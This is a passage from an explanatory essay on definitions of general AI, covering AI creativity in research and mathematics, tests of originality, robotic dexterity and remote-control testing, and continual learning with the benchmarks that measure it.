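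Research ideas are a harder test, because nobody knows their value until someone tries them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in natural language processing write project proposals and an AI system write others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI's proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84.

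In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. Reviewers of the original proposals had probably given the AI credit for ideas that sounded new but weren't very useful.

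The first of these studies also found that the AI repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic, only about 200 (5%) were distinct. Different models also repeat each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

These models are all old now, and newer ones probably write better stories and proposals, but it is less certain that their output is more varied. Sameness hardly matters when a mathematician needs one construction that works, since 3,999 failures use only computing time, but it matters much more when thousands of novelists or research groups ask similar models what to do next.

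### Solving problems and choosing them

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance result, at first misheard the news and thought AI had proved Erdős right. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved to learn that AI had instead found a counterexample. He thought a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would have needed a major new idea.

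Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert could try every possible k-bit hint. There are about a thousand ten-bit hints and about a million twenty-bit hints, so a proof that needs a few more surprising ideas is far harder to find. Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed fairly few hints, starting with "look for a counterexample".

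AI has since produced famous proofs as well. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a 1979 conjecture that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation, are different, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. AI's mathematical creativity can therefore no longer be dismissed as luck with counterexamples.

The remaining dispute is about who chooses the problems. People had posed all of these questions decades earlier. Alonso (2026), in *Lista de usos y expectativas de la IA en matemáticas*, separates solving open problems from posing interesting new ones, introducing new concepts and developing new theories. OpenAI itself wrote in May that "People choose the problems that matter". *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) shows how little a person may need to contribute. Its author told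 ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might have a small counterexample. ChatGPT built one without further help, but the person had seen that the question was worth asking.

AI sometimes chooses a different problem from the one it was given. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where certain zeros of a function lie. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that fit the hypothesis. This is some evidence that Claude can judge what is achievable, although mathematicians already knew of the easier problem and Claude needed encouragement to continue.

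Ben Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark and only does what he could do himself, but faster. That is one user's impression, and it may partly reflect the tasks he gives it. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions, but these abilities are harder to test than problem-solving. Researchers could mix questions from AI and human mathematicians, hide who wrote them, and check years later which had led to useful work.

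### Tests of originality

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci based the Lovelace Test on her remark. To pass, a machine must produce something its designers can't explain, and it must do so through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fault.

Whether designers can explain a machine's output depends on their own knowledge as well as on the machine. If researchers learned to trace every step a model took in writing a poem, the model would stop passing the test, although the poem would be just as original. Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) drops the requirement that designers be unable to explain the output. Instead, a person asks for a kind of work, such as a story, and sets constraints on it, and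 a referee must agree that the request is realistic for an average human. This is a much fairer test of ordinary creativity, but the person still chooses the problem.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a far harder test, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of Boden's third kind of creativity, since Einstein replaced the idea of gravity as a force with the curvature of space and time.

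The Ranke-4B models, which a group including historians and economists announced in 2025, could be a starting point for Hassabis's test. They learned only from old texts, and the earliest version's texts stop at 1913. But the group built them to study the past, and they are small. A failure by such a model might only show that it had too little training. A success would be suspect if the data included a later edition with a modern introduction, or if the prompt hinted at curved space. Even asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would give the model the problem that Einstein chose for himself.

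Almost everyone would fail this test, including most physicists, so if the reference group is typical adults, AGI can't require a scientific revolution. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 100,000 people on a task most people can do, naming ten words as different in meaning as possible. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people did better on average than every model. Thinking of unrelated words is only a small part of creativity.

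The objection works against the claim that a system needs Einstein's originality to be as intelligent as an ordinary person, but not against Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those that only a few people have. Passing the harder test also wouldn't guarantee ordinary creativity, since a system that derived general relativity might still design nearly the same logo for 100 cafés.

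## Manual dexterity and physical work

Critics also object that benchmarks drawn from paid work leave out manual dexterity. This is true of GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which contain only digital tasks. O\*NET's *Browse by Abilities* defines manual dexterity as the ability to quickly move a hand, a hand and arm, or both hands to grasp, manipulate or assemble objects. It treats finger dexterity, the precise handling of very small objects, as a separate ability. The definition of manual dexterity includes speed, so a robot that took an hour to pack one box perfectly would still lack it.

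O\*NET also gives example tasks for levels of the ability, on a scale that goes up to 7. Screwing in a light bulb is level 1, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is level 4, and open-heart surgery is level 7. Singulariki's *Manual Dexterity*, an unofficial compilation of the database's ratings, lists the 40 occupations that rely on the ability most. All but general dentists (4.6) and oral surgeons (5.3) need a level between 3.0 and 4.1, close to the orange packer's. But a good orange packer can't always cut hair, so a robot that matched people at one level-4 task wouldn't necessarily match them at the others.

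### How much work depends on it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross and fine manipulation* reports that 98.8% of US workers in 2023 had jobs that required fine manipulation, which means picking, pinching or otherwise working mainly with the fingers. That figure excludes typing on an ordinary keyboard but includes writing and dialling a phone, so it doesn't separate accountants from electricians. The time workers spend using their hands shows the differences between jobs better. About 86% of barbers spend between a third and two-thirds of the day holding, turning or otherwise working with their hands, while 42% of computer programmers do so for no more than 2% of the day.

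One simple way to estimate how many jobs rely heavily on dexterity is to count the occupations in which O\*NET rates dexterity at least 3 out of 5 for importance. Singulariki counts 368 such occupations out of 894, and they employ about 32% of workers. Another way is to add up employment in the most manual occupational groups in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*.

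| Occupational group | Share of US employment |
|---|---|
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% |
| Production | 5.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 3.9% |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 2.9% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **34.6%** |

The two estimates are close, but both classify some jobs questionably. The table includes supervisors who rarely use tools and leaves out dentists and hairdressers. Adding healthcare support and personal care would raise its total to 41.4%. Singulariki's estimate probably also misses a lot of care work, since it counts only 3.9 million dexterity-dependent workers in health care and social assistance, while the country has 3.3 million registered nurses and 4.0 million home health and personal care aides. At least one of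 these occupations must be mostly below the cut-off, though both involve a lot of work with the hands. About a third of employment is a reasonable estimate, or two-fifths if care work counts.

This matters for the definition in OpenAI's charter. If a third of jobs need dexterity, a system without it could do no more than about two-thirds of them, which would still be "most" jobs but well short of "almost all". Dexterity may count for less if work is weighted by pay. Production workers, for example, held 5.7% of jobs in May 2024 but earned only about 4.2% of wages.

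Two-thirds is also an upper limit, because a lot of other work has to be done in a particular place. The bureau's *Occupational Requirements Survey* found that telework was available to 14.7% of workers in 2025. Some of the others could probably work from home if their employers let them, so the remaining 85.3% overstates how much work requires someone to be on site.

All these figures describe how people do a job, and a machine may do it differently. The bureau counts a truck driver's steering as work with the hands, but a driverless truck needs no hands to steer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that people have come to expect human-level city driving from driverless robotaxis. A machine can therefore be highly competent at a physical task without any dexterity. Driving is easier than handling objects in one respect, because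 a driver mostly tries not to touch things.

Employers can also change the objects to suit the machine. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and the suction cups that lift them developed together, until suction became the fastest and easiest way to pick up a parcel. A warehouse that uses such packaging could replace a lot of manual labour with a robot that would be useless in a home kitchen.

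### Why it was once part of the idea

The kitchen used to be a standard example of what general AI should handle. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "grease a car" and "have a fight", as well as read Shakespeare and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. People often attribute the later coffee test, set in a stranger's kitchen, to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

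This tests generality because the robot has to work in a stranger's kitchen. A factory arm could make a thousand pots of coffee with a machine bolted down in front of it. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot has to find the coffee, work out which button does what, and open whatever packet or jar the owner uses. This takes perception, planning and dexterity together, so a failure doesn't show which of them the robot lacked.

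In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the other way round. Computers could do difficult mathematics long before robots could reliably turn a doorknob. Moravec attributed this to seeing and moving having evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time. People move without noticing how much their brains are doing, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much processing it takes.

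The narrower definitions of AGI came about because robots kept struggling to handle objects, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. That is a bad reason to change a definition of intelligence, because failure to meet a requirement doesn't show that the requirement is wrong. But the narrower definitions could still be right, and some philosophers have defended them on better grounds.

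### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues, who argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence, think that the demand for a body is a bias people apply only to AI. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they give several examples:

- People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio.
- They would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat.
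- Something that answered every question accurately but never moved would seem "profoundly intelligent".
- The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it.

They conclude that motor ability is separable from general intelligence. Johnson reports their related point that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which people can't do. They would ask why a general intelligence must have human motor skills if it can lack those of an octopus.

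Daniel Story's objection that they chose the human standard themselves applies here too. He grants that the radio alien might be intelligent, but not that it would have AGI by their definition, because it lacks motor control, which he counts as a core human cognitive ability. His argument depends on whether motor control is cognitive. O\*NET classifies manual dexterity as a "psychomotor" ability, separate from the cognitive ones, but counts imagining how an object will look after someone moves it as cognitive. Among researchers who build ability profiles, Burnell and colleagues include motor control, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't.

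Will Conner, another commenter, thinks that Chen and colleagues answered the wrong objection. As far as he knows, no serious expert says that intelligence requires a human body, and many call some molluscs intelligent. He thinks the more plausible objection is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. He agrees that the alien and the brain in a vat seem intelligent, but says this doesn't establish that they are *generally* intelligent. He also notes that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative.

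Conner's version is stronger, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires manual dexterity. A program that writes code, reads the error message and tries again is already adapting to feedback from its surroundings, so Conner would need a further reason why the feedback has to be physical. One possible reason is that physical feedback is different in kind, because someone holding a slipping glass has a fraction of a second to react and can't undo the fall. Adjusting a grip in time involves prediction and learning, and it seems arbitrary to count these as mental abilities when someone plays chess but not when they catch a glass.

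Stephen Hawking had motor neurone disease, which damages the nerves that carry commands to the muscles. He grew up with working hands, and after he lost the use of them he could presumably still have told a helper how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. His case shows that someone can lose the ability to move and keep their intelligence, but not that a system with a capable body is just as intelligent if it can't work out how to use it.

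David Duffy, also on Daily Nous, expects part of the problem to be temporary. Spatial reasoning is basic to animals and to infants who can't yet talk, and he thinks language models are weak at it because they are trained mainly on one kind of data. He suggests that this weakness may be overcome, as chatbots' early trouble with arithmetic was. But a model that reasoned perfectly about where to put a cup could still lack the motor control to put it there.

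### The remote-control test

A simple experiment can show whether a robot fails at a task because of its body or because of the AI controlling it. A person operates the robot remotely and attempts the task, and then the AI attempts it with the same robot. If the person succeeds and the AI fails, the robot's body was good enough and the problem is the AI's control.

| Person controlling the robot | AI controlling the robot | What it shows |
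|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Both the body and the AI's control are good enough for this task |
| Succeeds | Fails | The gap is in control |
| Fails | Succeeds | The body is good enough, but the person couldn't use it well |
| Fails | Fails | The body, the remote link or the control could be at fault |

With success rates, testers can also estimate how large each gap is. Let b be the success rate of people using their own hands, r their success rate when they control the robot remotely, and a the AI's success rate with the same robot. Then

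b − a = (b − r) + (r − a)

The first bracket is the loss from the robot's body and the remote link, and the second is the loss from the AI's control. Suppose people can plug in and fill a coffee machine 98% of the time with their own hands and 70% of the time through the robot, while the AI manages 40%. Of the 58-point gap, 28 points come from the body and the link. The other 30 come from control, and only those are evidence about the AI's mind.

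If a person can do a task by operating the robot, its body is good enough for that task. But a person may fail even when the body is good enough, because they see the fingers badly or feel nothing through the controls, while an AI can read the position of every joint directly. So r can underestimate what the robot's body allows, and the control gap may be larger than it looks. The operator also needs time to practise, and the operator and the AI should have the same time limit. Otherwise an operator who takes ten minutes over a ten-second task would make the body seem better than it is. Testers would also have to use kitchens that were not in the AI's training data, or they would be measuring success in familiar conditions, like a factory arm's.

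### What remote control has shown so far

Robot developers already record one side of this comparison when they train their machines. Brooks quotes a description of the usual method from Benjie Holson, his colleague at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI. A person controls the robot by moving a second copy of it, or with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Developers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings.

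When a robot learns a task this way, a person has already done that task with the same body. If the trained network then fails at it, the body isn't the cause, unless a new setting demands something that the recordings didn't. Brooks says that human-like robot hands in videos often do one task well but "do not generalize at all well beyond that task." If the operator could still do the task in the new setting, the failure would reflect a gap in control. Brooks doesn't give success rates for people and AI on the same robot, so we can't tell from his account how large that gap is.

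Holson's list of limitations points to the other gap, in the body and the link:

- Operators get no good information about the forces at the robot's wrists.
- They can't do much more with the fingers than open and close them.
- They feel almost nothing that the robot touches.
- Judging by videos, the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres.

Folding a towel doesn't require anything the robot lacks. It can pinch a corner, pull, look at the result and try again, and an error of two centimetres hardly matters. This helps explain why robots can now learn to do laundry, which Scientific American used in 2024 as an example of what most robots can't do. A person operating the robot would fail to strike a match or thread a needle, just as the AI would, so failing at these tasks is weak evidence about the AI's intelligence.

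Factories and warehouses mostly avoid the problem of dexterity. Brooks reports that the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that move together and apart, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the common alternative. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of the two-fingered hand. According to Brooks, nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

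Holson has proposed a much harder set of fifteen tasks for humanoid robots, all of which an eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. These would be good tasks for the remote-control test, because most people could do them easily with their own hands, but it is unclear how well they would do with a robot's.

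This describes robots as of September 2025. Some of the limits may have changed since then. Better sensors or remote controls would change r as well as a.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks's essay is mainly an attack on the plan to train humanoid robots by showing them films of people. The robot maker Figure had just announced that its humanoids would learn new skills from first-person videos of everyday life. Tesla, according to a press report that Brooks quotes, was giving up motion-capture suits and remote control for its Optimus robot. Its workers instead recorded chores such as folding a T-shirt while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks argues roughly as follows:

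1. Learning from huge amounts of data has worked very well for recognising speech, labelling images and producing text.
2. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that kept the right information. Speech systems, for instance, cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks.
3. They could do this because people already had ways to record speech, images and language and reproduce them elsewhere. No such tradition exists for touch.
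4. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch.
5. Videos of hands leave touch out, so a robot can't learn dexterity from them.

For the fourth step, Brooks cites research on the hand. The hand's hairless skin has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force.

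His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She fumbles repeatedly, can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

But she does light the match. The experiment shows that touch at the fingertips makes a person much faster, and speed is part of dexterity, but it doesn't show that the task requires such touch. She also still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of experience with matches, and a robot trained on video would have neither. Two videos of one person aren't enough to tell how much each of these helped.

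Supporters of video training have a reasonable case. Figure points out that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so what it learns from film of people should transfer to its own body. Christian Hubicki, who directs a robotics laboratory in Florida, told Business Insider that Tesla's multiple cameras probably capture small details such as the positions of joints and fingers. Brooks would reply that these positions don't show how much force the hand applies. A hand holding an egg looks almost identical on film to one holding a stone of the same size, and a robot that gripped the egg as hard as the stone would break it.

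A more general reply comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which Brooks discusses. Sutton argued that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Brooks answers that people built a good deal of knowledge into the famous successes too, but he concedes that language models became fluent without the direct experience of the world that nearly everyone had expected them to need. After that, it is hard to be confident that any particular kind of data is indispensable. A robot might make up for poor touch with something people don't have, such as a camera in its hand, which Brooks's former company sold in the 2010s.

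Brooks's third step is also a claim about what people have built so far, and researchers are working on it. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's movements and records what it touches, and the person feels some of the force at the joints. Such a device would improve the remote-control test as well as the training data, because the operator would get some physical feedback.

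Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His argument supports this only weakly. He gives good reasons to doubt that video alone will be enough to teach robots dexterity, but the delay depends on how soon someone collects better data, and he bases the figure on his own rule of thumb. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled robots and some investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are coming. Tesla has a larger interest on the other side, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that its Optimus humanoid could bring in $30 trillion in revenue.

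If Brooks is right about touch, many of the robots' failures are like Hawking's inability to pick up a cup, and are poor evidence that the AI lacks intelligence. But Brooks also objects that most developers train a robot to map what it senses at each moment directly to its next action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go, as the woman with numb fingers did when she stopped to straighten the matches in the box before trying again. A robot that never came up with that step would be missing a mental ability, even if its sense of touch were perfect.

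## Learning online

Critics say that benchmarks of paid work also leave out learning online, which means lasting learning from experience, not learning over the internet. People do it in almost any new job. Suppose a woman joins a small consultancy as an assistant. Nobody gives her a list of rules, but after six months she knows that the founder means no when he writes "interesting" on a draft, and that he wants two-page reports while everyone else wants eight pages.

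### Five ways to learn a firm's rules

An AI assistant in the same job could pick up these rules in five ways, which people often confuse.

A model can learn most quickly from what is already in its context window. If a colleague explains what "interesting" means, the model can apply that definition for the rest of the session. Its weights stay the same, and the next session starts without the definition.

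Written notes last longer. The model writes "'interesting' from the founder means no" in a file, and the harness loads that file every morning. By June the file may have hundreds of lines, some wrong or out of date, and it contains only what the model could put into words.

The harness can also keep every email and conversation for the model to search. Before sending the founder a draft in May, the model looks up his earlier comments and finds the explanation from January. The two-page rule is harder to find because nobody stated it. The founder sent back the long reports, so the model would have to retrieve a dozen emails and notice what they have in common.

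The developer controls periodic retraining. In April it releases a new version that writes better reports in general but has no information about the founder unless the firm's records were in the training data, and many firms wouldn't allow that.

Finally, the model itself can change while it is in use. Every week, the system adjusts the model's weights to reflect that week's drafts and the founder's reactions. By June, like the human assistant, the model writes him two-page reports without reading a note or searching for an email, but it might also have started writing them for everyone else.

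*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional work, describes all lasting changes with one formula:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness has stored, e is the new experience and U is the update method. Notes and saved records change only s, while retraining changes θ. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) likewise counts both stored information and weight updates as learning during use if they affect later behaviour.

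Changing some weights isn't enough for lasting learning, though. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) presents a method that updates a small set of "fast weights" as the model reads a prompt. As *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains, such fast weights are a memory for one sequence of text, and the model's main parameters stay fixed. They are closer to the context window than to six months of experience. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes other methods that try to make such learning permanent through a periodic "sleep" phase, which transfers what the model learned in context into its long-term parameters.

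### Regret and forgetting

The usual measure of learning from a stream of examples is regret. In each round t, the learner applies its current rule w_t and then finds out how well it did. After T rounds,

regret = [ℓ_1(w_1) + … + ℓ_T(w_T)] − min_w [ℓ_1(w) + … + ℓ_T(w)]

where ℓ_t(w) is the loss from using rule w in round t, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second bracket is the loss from the single fixed rule that would have done best over all the rounds, which nobody could have known in advance.

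Suppose the assistant writes 100 reports and gets 18 wrong, while the best fixed rule would have got six wrong. Her regret is the difference, 12. If she gets only eight of the next 100 wrong, and the fixed rule again gets six wrong, her total regret rises to 14, but her regret per report falls from 0.12 to 0.07. An assistant who forgot everything overnight and kept getting 18 wrong in every hundred would have a total regret of 24 after 200 reports, and her regret per report would stay at 0.12.

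Regret depends only on the work that comes up. If the assistant forgets how to prepare invoices and nobody asks for one, her regret stays the same.

Forgetting is a serious problem for neural networks, because training on something new can overwrite weights that an old skill depends on. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this finding to research from 1989. A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show how it happens. The model predicts the right length for a report as

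pages = a + b × f

where f is 1 if the report is for the founder and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero.

1. The model trains on the founder's reports, which should be two pages long. Both weights affect these predictions equally, so standard training raises each of them to 1, and the model correctly predicts 1 + 1 = 2.
2. It then trains on everyone else's reports, which should be eight pages long. Only a affects these predictions, so training raises a to 8 and leaves b at 1.
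3. For the founder, the model now predicts 8 + 1 = 9 pages.

The model could have fit both rules, with a = 8 and b = −6. But the second round of training included none of the founder's reports, so nothing in it lowered b. Mixing some of his reports with the new ones, a method called replay, would have led the model to the right answer. Other methods reduce how much training changes the weights that matter most for old skills, or add new weights for new skills.

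Backward transfer measures how much new learning damages or improves old skills. If A(j, i) is the score on task i just after learning task j, then for T tasks

backward transfer = the average of A(T, i) − A(i, i) over all tasks i before the last

Suppose an AI assistant learns three tasks in order, with these scores:

| Just after learning | Invoices | Letters | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 90% | 20% | 10% |
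| Letters | 70% | 85% | 15% |
| Scheduling | 60% | 75% | 80% |

Scores fell from 90% to 60% on invoices and from 85% to 75% on letters, so backward transfer is (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20 percentage points. A positive figure would mean that later learning had improved the older skills. Backward transfer is informative only alongside the scores on new tasks, because a system that learns nothing new won't forget anything either.

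*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets out a test of this kind for language models. The researchers train a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and check whether every earlier fact remains usable. For comparison, they put the relevant fact in the original model's prompt. This comparison is demanding because an assistant with good notes has the same advantage.

### Why one-shot tests miss it

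GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index use self-contained, one-shot tasks, so a system doesn't need to find out what a client prefers, and nothing it learns on one task improves its score on later ones.

Two AI assistants might both succeed on 70% of reports on their first day, but after a hundred reports one might reach 90% while the other stays at 70%. A one-shot benchmark would score both at 70%, however many tasks it contained.

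Giving a system the same tasks in a row, with its memory switched on, wouldn't solve the problem. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, point out that the tasks in ordinary benchmarks are independent by design, so experience of one is little help with the next. A rising score could also just mean that the later tasks were easier. They therefore run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once without, and define

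gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

One-shot benchmarks measure only the reward without experience.

### The argument about employees

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, made the best-known case that this gap matters. Patel, a podcaster, had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

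1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.
2. Language models don't improve this way. If one makes a mistake, the user can only rewrite its instructions.
3. Written instructions are a poor substitute for practice.
4. Models can therefore do many of the tasks in a job without being able to work as employees.

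For the third step, Patel imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes notes for the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No student would learn this way. When he wrote an essay with a model, he also noticed that its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but by the end of the session it had lost what it learned from them. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

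A broader argument is that a system with fixed skills isn't generally intelligent, however many it has. When we say someone can play a competitive game, we assume they can respond to a strategy they have never seen. A program might beat a professional over five games but lose a hundred-game match spread over a month, because the professional would study it between games. The players who found reliable ways to beat OpenAI Five did much the same. Most jobs also change, so a fixed set of skills gradually goes out of date.

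This argument is right about programs like OpenAI Five but too strong for current language models, whose behaviour can change while their weights stay fixed. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played them. However, a model with frozen weights can't keep that knowledge for the next session without outside help.

A system can be called general because developers can train it for many tasks or because it can learn many tasks in use. A model can be general in the first sense if the same training methods work for law, programming and spreadsheets. A new employee is general in the second sense, since she can learn the firm's unusual booking software without anyone retraining her. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Patel on the practice environments that AI companies pay for to teach models to use web browsers or Excel. He argues that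 this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

Heavy spending on training models in specific skills is only weak evidence that they can't learn for themselves. Employers send staff on Excel courses even though most could teach themselves, and training a model once makes even more sense when a company will run millions of copies of it.

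Whether the missing ability rules out generality depends on the definition. It does under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires every main mental ability, and they gave GPT-5 zero for long-term storage. If "general" means able to do most mental tasks, the answer depends on how many of those tasks require months of experience. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form most new long-term memories, yet he still did well on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, but he needed care from others for the rest of his life. His case supports Patel's claim about employment more than the claim that a mind without lasting learning can't be general.

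### Notes, long contexts and new versions

One reply is that a model with good notes and a long context doesn't need to change its weights. Patel expects written summaries to be brittle. He reports that the coding tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it.

But his saxophone students receive only the teacher's notes, while an AI assistant can reread every draft and every correction. For work that consists mostly of text, this record contains much of what a person would have learned from. Such a record is less useful for learning the saxophone, where much of the skill is in the lips and fingers.

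Length is a more practical difficulty. If the assistant reads and writes 20,000 words a day, six months of work adds up to about 2.5 million words, or 25 long novels. Rereading all of it before every task would be slow and expensive, and selecting only the relevant parts brings back the problems with notes and searches.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies differently in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, arguing that models without lasting learning could still transform the economy because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. For example, the founder could write down his rules, as warehouses adopted packaging that suits suction cups. His argument is a good reason to doubt Patel's estimate for white-collar jobs, but such changes wouldn't make the models more general, because people would be doing the adapting.

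Developers release new versions every few months, so one could say that the product learns even if each model doesn't. New versions can supply knowledge that many users need, such as a change in tax law or a new programming language, but not the founder's taste in reports. An assistant should also do better the day after a mistake, without waiting for the next release. Patel himself thinks that AI could eventually have an advantage over people here, because its copies could pool what they learn in different jobs. That would first require each copy to learn something useful in its own job.

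### Tests over a series of tasks

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents improve with experience, and one of them includes a direct comparison with people. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. Players had five rounds in most games and ten in the hardest. In half of the games, the characters or layout changed between rounds while the rules stayed the same. The models' weights never changed, so agents could improve only by using information the harness saved.

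Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table gives peak scores and learning gains. Peak scores are scaled so that 100 is a reference score at or near the best possible. The learning gain is the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few.

| Player | Peak score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | +27.1 |
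| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between rounds | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people still outscored every agent. However, the top row combines different people, the highest scorer in each game, whereas the agents' figures average three separate trials, which favours the people. The agents had an advantage too, because they could write programs and the students couldn't. Even so, the best agents were far ahead of the average student. Opus 5 without memory had a negative gain, which suggests that the other agents improved because of the experience they kept.

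Some of the agents' failures resembled the ones Patel described. In a game about combining gems, one harness turned a single failed combination into a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Keeping complete records sometimes worked better than extracting lessons from them, because the agent could go back to the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved less than half as fast when the characters or layout changed between rounds, whereas Opus 5's improvement slowed only slightly.

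Asawa and colleagues tested agents on more realistic work in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent earns more reward if it needs fewer queries, so remembering such details helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in context, achieved 25.4% of the improvement available to it. With a notepad instead, the same model achieved 18.2%. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. These models are several releases old, so newer ones may do better.

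*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a job. Experts wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, an engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second attempt.

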